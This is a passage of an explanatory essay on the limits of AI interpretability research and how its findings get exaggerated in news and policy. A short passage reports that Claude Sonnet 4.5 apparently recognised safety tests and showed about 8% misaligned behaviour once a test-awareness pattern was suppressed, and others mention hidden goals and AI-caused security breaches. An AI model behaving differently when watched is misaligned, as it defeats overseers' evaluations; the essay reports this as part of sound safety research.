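With 100 copies, *p* is 1/101, or about 0.01, if no copy matches the real network. If 30 copies match it, *p* is 31/101, or about 0.31, and the finding could easily have come from a network without the supposed mechanism.

The paper applies this test to BERT. Probes for whether a film review was favourable beat guessing at every layer, but no layer did significantly better than the randomised copies, although the later layers showed a clear upward trend. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers passed. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, because much of it comes with the words themselves and survives random layers, but this isn't evidence that the model works out the grammar there.

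The result also depends on what researchers randomise. In a test on Pythia-160M, they tried to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the model's activations for the place names. They kept the learned codes for words and randomised only the layers that process them. The codes alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the codes alone and, by the end of the network, clearly better than random layers. The trained layers therefore added something, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

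These controls need fairly little compute, since researchers do not have to retrain the model and 20 copies are enough to reach a *p* below 0.05. The paper answers the objection that better methods would make the controls unnecessary by arguing that many improvements so far, such as random baselines and limits on probe complexity, are themselves statistical remedies. It also calls for researchers to report how uncertain a finding is and which rival explanations remain. A comparison with random networks can't show which explanations remain, because several may depend on what the network has learned.

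### Several circuits for one behaviour

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for rival explanations in a network small enough to search thoroughly. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, a function that is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They ran every possible sub-network on its own and found 85 that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. They then interpreted the neurons in each as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per sub-network, or about 45,500 in total.

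Méloux and colleagues also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that matched the intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed the neurons, made the corresponding change in the algorithm and checked that the outputs agreed. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to map them onto the network, so even a causal test did not single out one explanation. The totals exaggerate the disagreement a user would notice, because the same algorithm in different neurons counts as a separate explanation.

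*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example of how different circuits can explain the same decisions. In a loan version of it, *X* is 1 if the applicant has missed a payment and 0 otherwise. Two parts of the model, A and B, each copy *X*, and the model rejects the application if either part is 1. A researcher who switches off B will find that A alone reproduces every decision, and one who switches off A will find the same for B. Researchers can't choose between the two circuits by preferring the smaller one, because each has one part.

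The paper defines the error of an explanation *e* as an average over a chosen set of questions about the model:

*L*(*e*) = average over questions *q* of *D*(model's answer to *q*, answer given by *e*),

where *D* measures how far apart the two answers are. If the only question is what the model decides for ordinary applicants, the circuits "A", "B" and "A and B" all have an error of zero. Further questions can separate them. Suppose the researcher takes an applicant who has missed no payments and forces one part to 1:

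| | Ordinary applicants | Force A to 1 | Force B to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real model | Rejects if *X* = 1 | Rejects | Rejects |
| Circuit A | Rejects if *X* = 1 | Rejects | Accepts |
| Circuit B | Rejects if *X* = 1 | Accepts | Rejects |
| Circuit A and B | Rejects if *X* = 1 | Rejects | Rejects |

Only the circuit with both parts matches the model throughout. Without the extra experiments, the researcher should report all three circuits instead of choosing one.

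How much this matters depends on what the explanation is used for. In all three circuits, the missed payment leads to the rejection, so an applicant looking for the reason could rely on any of them. An engineer trying to stop the model from using missed payments could not rely on them in the same way, because disabling A alone would change nothing. The example is also easier than a real case because its designer knows which experiment distinguishes the circuits, whereas finding such experiments in a large network is an open problem.

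When Méloux and colleagues widened their networks' hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of rival circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, but only up to four functions. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. All of these networks are tiny compared with a language model. Méloux and colleagues accept that larger systems may behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects this needs to show why.

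Another reply is that an explanation need not be unique if it helps people predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues treat this as reasonable. Such an explanation is enough for an engineer who can test whether a change works, but it would not help a court decide which of two incompatible accounts of a past decision was true.

### Features that change with the random seed

Features raise the same problem. An autoencoder starts training from random numbers set by a value called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same data in the same order and changed only the seed. They paired the features of two autoencoders as closely as possible, and counted a feature as shared if it and its partner had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder.

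The two autoencoders for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features. Those for the larger Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared 30%. Even across nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of features appeared in only one. Some of these had clear meanings. For example, one run produced a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the feature paired with it in another run responded to single characters or small groups of characters inside longer words. A researcher who had trained only the second autoencoder might have concluded that the model had no feature for these country names.

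The overlap fell as the number of features grew and rose with longer training. Autoencoders with the older sparsity penalty, which Templeton and colleagues used on Claude 3 Sonnet, were more stable than the newer kind that produced the 30% and 42% figures. The results may therefore overstate the problem for the Claude work, although its much larger number of features would tend to lower the overlap.

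Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They found that the features that reappear when an autoencoder is retrained with a different random seed carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of wording. As a group, they occupied much the same region of activation space in each run, so different runs may divide the same region into different features, with no single division being the true one. The researchers built more stable autoencoders by combining features from several runs.

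A feature found under several seeds is therefore better evidence than one found once. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that similar performance does not guarantee reproducible features, so an autoencoder's overall performance cannot replace checking across seeds.

### DeepMind's comparison with simple probes

A partial or unstable tool might still be useful. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders could help recognise harmful requests to the model Gemma 2 9B. They compared the autoencoders with a linear probe, which multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. They trained on about 4,000 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources, some disguised in unfamiliar ways. They expected the autoencoders to do better than the probe on these new prompts, because a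 classifier built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up coincidental patterns in the training data.

Instead, the linear probe did better on the new prompts. It scored 0.999, which is the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Classifiers that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training prompts. Those that used about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. When the researchers ran a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activation, its performance on new prompts fell by 0.048, a sign that the reconstruction had lost relevant information.

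The autoencoder did help the team find a flaw in the training data. One of its features responded to question marks, which led them to notice that only the harmless examples contained questions. They corrected this before the final comparison, so the linear probe benefited too. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also found such flaws with simpler methods. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they write that they "were initially tricked by promising results" for autoencoders, which disappeared when they looked hard for a strong alternative.

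The linear probe's success supports only the claim that information about harmful intent is present in the model. Smith and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder may have failed because the model has no simple concept of harmful intent, or because the model has one that the autoencoder didn't capture. They made autoencoder research a lower priority, partly because other groups had found similar results on other tasks, but kept autoencoders as one of several tools.

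In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* extended this reasoning to the DeepMind team's whole strategy. The post recommends choosing a task with a measurable result and trying the simplest methods first, even if that only means reading the model's written reasoning. Its main example comes from Anthropic, where tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misaligned behaviour. Researchers suspected that the model was recognising the tests. When they subtracted from its activations a pattern associated with being tested, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. This showed that the reassuring result was unreliable, although the researchers had nothing like a complete explanation of the model. Autoencoders did no better than this simpler method.

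The post still recommends autoencoders for finding things that nobody thought to look for, such as a model's hidden goal. A commenter objected to the post's wider strategy, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the practical benefits of their discoveries. The DeepMind team accepts that undirected research may lead to larger breakthroughs and wants part of the field to continue it. But the team argues that more researchers should move towards measurable tasks, because it found that it could easily fool itself without them.

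### What reconstructions and chosen examples leave out

DeepMind could detect the missing information because it knew what to look for. In most cases the true features are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features. On average 20 were active at a time, and individual features appeared anywhere from about once in 16 samples to once in 316,000. All four types of autoencoder they tested explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were common ones.

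An autoencoder can score high while omitting so many features because common features account for most of the activity. At the frequencies in this experiment, the most common 8% of features produce roughly 55% of all activations. But a decision can depend on a rare feature. If a loan model had a feature for a certain kind of fraud that was active in one application in 10,000, an autoencoder could omit it with almost no effect on its average score. If that feature led the model to reject an applicant, an explanation based on the autoencoder could leave out the reason.

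Some of what autoencoders fail to reconstruct comes from how researchers train them. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained autoencoders only on medical text and got better reconstructions than with broad training data. A specialised autoencoder may therefore be better for explaining a medical model's decisions, although a better reconstruction would not show which features mattered to a particular diagnosis.

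Published examples also leave out the features and prompts that researchers could not explain. Smith and colleagues point out that an average over all features can mislead too, because it gives features that are hardly ever active the same weight as those that are always active. For example, an autoencoder might have 990 clear features, each active on one token in 10,000, and 10 obscure features, each active on half of all tokens. A report that 99% of its features are interpretable would be correct, but on a typical token about five obscure features would be active and usually no clear one. Smith and colleagues recommend weighting each feature by how often it is active, which comes closer to what someone would see when examining a particular decision.

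Lindsey and colleagues estimate that circuit tracing succeeds about a quarter of the time. This estimate is more informative than any collection of case studies because it includes the failures.

### Is a complete explanation possible?

Some critics blame these difficulties on the aim of the research rather than on immature tools. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (May 2025) that AI models are complex systems, which are hard to explain in terms of their smallest parts. Hendrycks has worked on a "top-down" alternative called representation engineering, which starts from patterns across many neurons. Commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, he called DeepMind's change of course "entirely foreseeable".

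Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford University, has answered such sceptical views. His work with Atticus Geiger and others on causal abstraction gives one reason to think that a complex network can have a short explanation. The explanation is a small algorithm, and researchers match each of its steps to a group of neurons or a pattern across them. They replace the value of one group or pattern with its value from another run, make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the answers. If the answers agree across many swaps, the algorithm correctly describes the network at a coarser level, even though it omits most of the individual calculations.

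The XOR network showed that more than one algorithm can agree with a network on the swaps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also cites a proof by Sutter and colleagues that existing methods of this kind can, in general, produce explanations for random networks. The paper leaves open whether a network implements one true algorithm, but points out that anyone who believes it does needs evidence that rules out the alternatives. Those who only want a useful explanation still need to compare it with what they would find in a random network.

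DeepMind's results support Hendrycks's position less than his comment suggests. The linear probe that beat the autoencoder also reads a model's internals, and the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded by changing them. Both are evidence against a particular tool and against the need for complete explanations, but neither shows complete explanations are impossible. The XOR network is better evidence of a limit in principle, though that limit is not complexity. The network had only six hidden neurons, and the researchers could observe every value and run every sub-network, yet thousands of explanations passed their tests.

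Some of the other problems are specific to particular tools. Researchers can already reduce the dependence on random seeds by combining several runs, improve reconstructions by training on a narrower subject, and replace scores that a random network can match. Even with better tools, they will have to choose which questions an explanation must answer, and explanations that give the same answers to those questions may differ on others. People can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting parts, so any account of a large model that is short enough to follow will leave things out. Such an account can still support a statement about one decision if researchers have checked that the omitted parts would not have changed the outcome.

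## How does a research finding become a headline or a policy argument?

Most people outside the field don't read the papers that contain such checks. They hear about the findings from a company's announcement, a news article, a colleague, or a letter to a government, and each retelling can leave out a condition the finding depended on. Three cases between 2023 and 2026 have enough of a public record to compare the wording at each step.

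### From the circuit-tracing papers to Fortune

On 27 March 2025 Anthropic published its two papers on circuit tracing, together with a summary for general readers called *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. The summary compares the method to a microscope, which shows a small part of something at a time. Fortune covered the work the same day in *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI’s ‘black box’* (Kahn, 2025), which compared the method to fMRI, the scans neuroscientists use to find which brain regions play the biggest role in a task.

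The fMRI comparison understates the method because a scan only records activity, whereas Anthropic's researchers also changed the model's features and checked whether the answer changed. It also overstates the method's coverage, since a scan covers the whole brain and the graphs cover a small fraction of what the model does. The comparison may also be less reassuring than it sounds, because fMRI analysis without correction for multiple comparisons once showed apparent brain activity in a dead salmon.

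Kahn opens with the phrase "fundamental breakthrough", which he attributes to the researchers. He then writes in his own voice that they resolved several key questions about how Claude "and probably most other LLMs" work. This extends causal claims about individual prompts in one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to a whole class of systems. "Probably" is a fair hedge, but later evidence was mixed. For example, Kahn writes that Claude chooses a rhyming word in advance and builds the line towards it, but the couplet experiments on open models gave different results for Gemma than for Qwen and Llama.

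A finding about invented calculations changed more as it was retold. When the model claimed to have used a calculator to find a cosine, the researchers concluded that it was probably guessing, but that their method might have missed a real calculation. Anthropic's summary keeps the conclusion but omits the caveat, stating that the techniques found no evidence at all of a calculation. Josh Batson, one of the researchers, gave Kahn almost the same sentence.

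In the article, Batson's sentence follows a description of a different case, an "easier question" that the model can answer at once but for which it invents a reasoning process. Kahn seems to have merged the cosine example with the sum 36 + 59, for which the model gave the right answer but described the wrong method. Readers are therefore told as fact that the model makes up its reasoning on easy questions, but the quotation that appears to support this is about a hard question.

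To his credit, Kahn reports at the end of his article that the method only approximates what happens inside Claude, that neurons outside the identified circuits may matter to some outputs, and that the method does not capture how the model shifts its attention between parts of a prompt. He adds that an expert needs several hours to work out the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words, and that nobody knows how to extend this to much longer prompts. But these limits come directly after Batson's contradictory remark that researchers can now "trace the entire reasoning process", and a reader who stops early will miss them.

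| Qualification | Anthropic's summary | Kahn |
|---|---|---|
| The graphs approximate the model and may misdescribe it | Kept | Kept |
| Even a short prompt takes an expert hours | Kept | Kept |
| The case studies concern one model | Kept | Weakened |
| The method may miss a calculation that took place | Lost | Lost |
| The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts | Lost | Lost |

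The last omission probably matters most to someone who wants to know why a model made a particular decision. Anthropic does say in its summary that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short and simple prompts. But that describes how complete a successful explanation is, not how often the method succeeds.

### Exaggeration in university press releases

Two of the missing qualifications had been dropped before Fortune published anything, so journalists can't be blamed for all of them. Research on health news found a similar pattern. Sumner and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011 with the journal papers behind them and the 668 news stories that followed. They recorded where the release or the story went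 further than the paper.

| How the claim went beyond the paper | Share of press releases | Share of news stories after such a release | Share of news stories after other releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave readers stronger or more direct advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Turned a correlation into a cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Applied animal results to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Sumner and colleagues expressed the association as an odds ratio. If *p*₁ is the share of exaggerated stories after an exaggerated release and *p*₀ the share after other releases, the odds ratio is

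[*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)] / [*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)].

For causal claims, the rounded percentages give an odds ratio of (0.81/0.19) / (0.18/0.82), or about 19, close to the 20 that the study reports. Exaggeration was four and a half times as common after an exaggerated release (81% versus 18%), not twenty times.

The study was observational, so it can't show that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Journalists may overstate the same findings that press officers do, even without the release's influence, and some will have read the paper themselves. Experiments that change the wording of releases can better test whether the releases are responsible. The study also measured exaggeration against the journal paper, which may itself overstate the results. Sumner and colleagues found little evidence that exaggerated releases attracted more coverage.

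There seems to be no comparable count for interpretability, and British health research in 2011 is a distant comparison. A university press office has an interest in making research sound important. A company like Anthropic does too, but it also sells the model it studies, and people may buy more of it if they believe someone can see how it works. Kahn makes this commercial link, writing that some businesses hesitate to use models because nobody understands them.

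### Amodei's "MRI for AI"

A month later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the same research in a personal essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He writes that the field has been trying to build the equivalent of a precise MRI that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model". Such a tool would support a claim to understand a model completely, but he presents it as a goal. He imagines developers scanning a model to diagnose a problem, treating it, and scanning again to see whether the treatment worked, as doctors do. The MRI comparison suggests a routine check-up that ends with a result, whereas the microscope comparison suggests a researcher patiently studying a specimen.

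The essay contains some of the strongest admissions of ignorance by any head of an AI company. Amodei writes that when a system summarises a financial document, nobody knows precisely why it chooses certain words or occasionally makes a mistake. He reports that Anthropic has found only a few circuits, by hand, and expects there to be millions. Near the end, however, he writes that researchers could not trace a neural network's thoughts a year earlier and that "today we can". A journalist could quote either passage accurately, but the two would give readers opposite impressions.

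Two of his examples also omit qualifications. For the Dallas prompt, he describes the two-step route through Texas but not the direct connection from Dallas to Austin. Anthropic's summary had already gone further by contrasting the two-step route with repeating a memorised answer, as if the model used only one of them.

The other example is the statement that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest autoencoder had 34 million features, but about 65% were dead, meaning they never activated in the researchers' sample. That leaves about 12 million that did. Amodei also cautions that many concepts may not have been found, since even a small model may contain a billion or more.

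Amodei would "bet strongly" that interpretability will become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. He also gives Anthropic's goal that by 2027 interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems". A reader could easily remember the 2027 goal as a prediction. In December 2026, when Lindsey announced that Anthropic's team had moved away from trying to understand networks fully, he wrote that its monitoring tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

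In the meantime, the optimistic account had spread. In January 2026, MIT Technology Review put mechanistic interpretability on its annual list of ten breakthrough technologies and described Anthropic's tools as a kind of microscope, though it acknowledged that researchers disagree about how far these techniques can go. A month earlier, Google DeepMind's team had announced that it was moving away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Few readers of such a list will expect a field's leading teams to be giving up on their original aim, even though the field can still deserve the word "breakthrough".

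Amodei was also writing for policymakers, and his requests assume that researchers cannot yet read a model's reasons. He opposes requiring companies to carry out "AI MRIs" because the practice is so undeveloped that it is unclear what a law should ask for. He wants companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He also supports controls on chip exports to China, partly to give researchers more time before the most powerful systems arrive.

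### Andreessen Horowitz and the "resolved" black box

In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz used a claim about interpretability to support its policy position. It told the US president, and later a House of Lords committee, that although advocates of AI safety rules often call models black boxes, "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", which ensured "the integrity of open-source code models". *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a web page that accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, quotes the passage in full. Yudkowsky and Soares are prominent advocates of halting the race to build superhuman AI, so they are hardly neutral, but the wording is not in dispute.

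The firm named no advance, model or method. "Resolved" implies a complete solution for every model, and the second half of the sentence adds a guarantee that would not follow even if the first half were true, because knowing why a model fails does not fix it.

Results published the same year were far from supporting this. Anthropic's best-known interpretability result of 2023 came from a small, one-layer model. Cammarata later recalled that the researchers there rated how interpretable individual neurons were on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. In an OpenAI project he had started, about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure.

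The sentence removed an objection to the policy the firm wanted. *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models*, the firm's submission to the Lords, defends open-source models as a way for academics to study AI without the restrictions of proprietary systems. It also warns that overbearing regulation could make the West lose its lead over China. Someone could accept both arguments, which are about access and competition, while thinking that models are entirely opaque. But releasing a model for anyone to use looks riskier if nobody can explain how it reaches its conclusions.

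Researchers objected quickly. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, said that almost anyone in machine learning should have known the statement was false, and that it was not "within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had made the same claim at a US Senate forum, later admitted when pressed that it was untrue. The signatories of the letter to the president included Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, the economist Tyler Cowen and the programmer John Carmack. Carmack said he had signed it without proofreading it. He called the claim "clearly incorrect" but said the issue did not matter much to him. According to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, neither the firm nor any signatory is known to have corrected the record with either government.

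The episode became part of an argument about whether interpretability researchers had invited such claims. In May 2024, when Anthropic published its work on Claude 3 Sonnet, a critic complained that the company's announcements emphasised progress and selected examples, and that broad statements such as "sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" contribute to the belief that the problem is solved. He accepted that the researchers were good at listing the remaining work, but thought they should word their claims to guard against misuse. Defenders blamed the investors for the error, replying that the researchers had never called interpretability solved and had said they were unable to evaluate their own features.

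The defenders have the stronger argument in this case. The Claude 3 Sonnet paper appeared after the claim, so it cannot have caused it, and it is hard to read "resolved" into results on a one-layer model. The advice to write defensively is still sensible, because policy writers tend to borrow single sentences, and a limitation stated three pages from the finding does little to prevent misreading.

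The claim's effect is less clear. In its February report on large language models, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (2024) criticised the government for focusing too narrowly on AI safety and wanted more attention to opportunities, which is broadly what Andreessen Horowitz had argued for. But the committee heard from many witnesses with views on competition and innovation, so this agreement is not evidence that the sentence about black boxes persuaded anyone.

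The web page that corrects the claim could also mislead readers. It answers the question in its title with a flat "No", and its authors add that interpretability has not achieved even one-thousandth of the understanding that IBM's engineers had of their chess program Deep Blue, a figure they admit they did not calculate. Yet they also describe an experiment by the research lab Transluce on a small Llama model that wrongly answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Some of the most active parts of the model were associated with dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and Bible verses, the model gave the right answer. The experiment gives good support for a causal claim about one decision, which a reader who took the "No" literally would not expect to be possible.

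### *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*

In October 2026 the optimistic claim came from someone within the field, Nick Cammarata, who had moved from OpenAI to the interpretability start-up Goodfire. He argued in a long essay that researchers could have studied neurons directly all along. He calls this a "working hypothesis" at the top of the page, but the title, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is unhedged, and in the line beneath it he states that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

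Cammarata's argument starts with InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers, including Cammarata, took such neurons as a sign of superposition, in which a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts together wherever they do not interfere. If networks do this, concepts that share a neuron need not have anything in common, and researchers must first separate them with a tool such as a sparse autoencoder.

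Cammarata now thinks that the field misread its main examples. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer had been easy to interpret. He retrained the network with ordinary improvements to its architecture, using the same size and training data, and 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, with a single neuron responding to many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated things as superposition would predict.

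For language models, he proposes that most apparent mixtures grow out of one original job. A neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would think its jobs were unrelated. Each neuron has two "poles", the positive and negative signs of its activation. From preliminary checks of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B model, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. If a neuron's poles were independent, only 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9) would have one main job at each pole.

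Cammarata warns that the percentage depends on how far one looks into weak activations and on what counts as one job. He does not think a single score is very important. He had removed the score from a draft, but early reviewers felt lost without at least a rough number.

Numbers spread easily, and this essay had a better one for a headline. On 16 October a Chinese technology site published 高 (2026), *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, which translates roughly as "Overturning everything! Nick Cammarata's long essay declares that AI is not a black box and 99% of neurons are clearly visible". The figure belongs to one layer of one retrained image network, but the headline applies it to AI in general. The headline also turns the essay's working hypothesis into a declaration. The qualifications it omits, unlike those missing from the Fortune article, were all in the opening paragraphs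 of the source.

MIT Technology Review gave its story of 19 October a headline about an "explosive claim that's upended the AI world", but some of the people it interviewed disagreed. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest that summarised the story, Christopher Potts of Stanford thought the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture significantly. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the leading models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic view of the field. Others called it the most important AI paper of the year. Cammarata acknowledged that some readers had taken his claims too far.

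Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% need not conflict, because Hilton's figure is a judgement about how much of a model's workings researchers can explain, while Cammarata's is an estimate of how many neuron poles have a describable function. Similarly, a person could know nine in ten words of a foreign language and still be unable to follow an argument in it, because the meaning also depends on how the words combine.

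### The measurements of November 2026

On 10 November, Goodfire published more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture-of-experts" model that sends each token to only a few of its many groups of neurons. On each pass, they switched off the 92.2% of these neurons with the weakest activations. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that each prediction depends mostly on a small minority of neurons, although a small average rise can include large changes on a few tokens.

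Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents describe each neuron, then tested the descriptions. Given only a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random text rarely resembles the neuron's subject. A harder test used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing the real neuron with the simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. They conclude that most neurons have one main function and a few have several, and they accept that some are genuinely mixed. Their paper is worded more carefully than the essay it accompanies.

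Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons add to a model's output. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron promotes the word "John" both in a question about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in a question about who wrote one of the Gospels. The texts that activate this neuron are unrelated, but it does the same thing to the output each time, so the percentage of neurons counted as "clean" depends on whether researchers examine inputs or outputs.

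In their second paper, Shone and Dunlap tested the neurons on practical tasks. Selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. DeepMind had found much the same for sparse autoencoders. The neurons did better at steering a model's behaviour, where they roughly matched trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models.

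A critical reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), appeared on 28 November. Tigges and colleagues had tested only one model to see how many neurons they could switch off, so inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss and counting the neurons each model had to keep for each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it had to keep was about 20 times as high, rising from roughly 14,000 to 286,000.

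That number matters more than the percentage to someone who wants an explanation. Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 had one clear job and a correct label, an account that preserved the model's predictions to this standard would list about 286,000 neurons for a single token. The labels would be a real advance over bare numbers because they would make it easier to find the neurons that affected the decision, but a reader would still have to search for them.

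In the reply, inneratom-ai also questions Goodfire's original figure. The researchers had left untouched one group of neurons that processes every token. inneratom-ai calculates that, with this group included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, rather than 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the necessary share to 12%. Neither correction overturns the finding that most activations contribute little. The 90% estimate has not yet been tested.

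All of these experiments used models whose internals anyone can examine. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praised Goodfire's work but regretted that outsiders cannot know whether the techniques apply to the leading companies' models, because those designs are secret. Still, testingthewaters thought it reasonable to expect that at least some of the work would transfer.

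### OpenAI and Goodfire

The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including its chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times in 2026. OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company that summer. The headline says Goodfire's technology "decodes" how AI thinks, while the description below it says the technology "aims to figure out" why models behave as they do. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* adds that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

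The essay probably did not convince Altman that models are no longer black boxes, because the contacts began in the summer, months before it appeared. Altman also had a practical reason to want help, and he could have known Cammarata's research from Cammarata's years at OpenAI. Interest in buying a company shows that executives think its tools may be useful, which is a much weaker belief than thinking the tools explain every decision.

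Goodfire reportedly turned the purchase down (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that would examine OpenAI's models from within the company. The announcement describes their work as independent evaluation. Goodfire's researchers will analyse the models' internals to monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's staff, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

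The task is more modest than the headlines. Engineers who monitor training can use an incomplete finding as a lead and then check it against the training data or the model's behaviour, as Anthropic's researchers did when they traced the unexpected Russian answers. A customer who receives an explanation of a single decision usually cannot check it in this way. Goodfire has promised to publish what it learns as the work progresses, which could help show whether its methods work on models that outsiders cannot inspect.

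## Do explanations make people follow a model when it is wrong?

People who cannot check an explanation may still act on it. To measure an explanation's effect, researchers give all participants the same kind of advice from a model, show only some of them an explanation, and count how often each group follows wrong advice. The explanations nearly always concern a single output, such as one diagnosis. The experiments did not have participants read news about interpretability before using a model, so they offer only indirect evidence about the effects of such news.

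### Right advice and wrong advice

Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, tested 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital. Each student read 15 cases and divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses. The student then saw a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o, which was right about 73% of the time, and divided the points again. The researchers paid students more for putting more points on the correct diagnosis. About half the students saw only a recommendation. The others also saw clinical reasons for it, such as where the patient felt pain. The 3,855 decisions gave these averages:

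| | Points on the correct diagnosis, no explanation | With explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 |
| Advice wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 |

The paper is a draft, and its abstract gives the two effects as +4.3 and −4.6, so their exact size is uncertain, but their direction is the same throughout. Explanations still raised average accuracy by about 3.3 points (0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9), because the advice was right far more often than wrong. If the same two effects held for a worse model, explanations would lower average accuracy only when the model was right less than 44% of the time, since 4.9 / (6.3 + 4.9) ≈ 0.44.

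The harm fell mainly on students who would otherwise have been right. Those who started with the correct diagnosis and then saw wrong advice had at first put 80% of their points on the correct answer. That share fell to 36% after wrong advice without an explanation and to 21% after wrong advice with one. The advice itself therefore caused most of the drop, and the explanation added 15 points to it. Students who started with a wrong diagnosis benefited by a similar amount, 13.8 points, when right advice came with an explanation.

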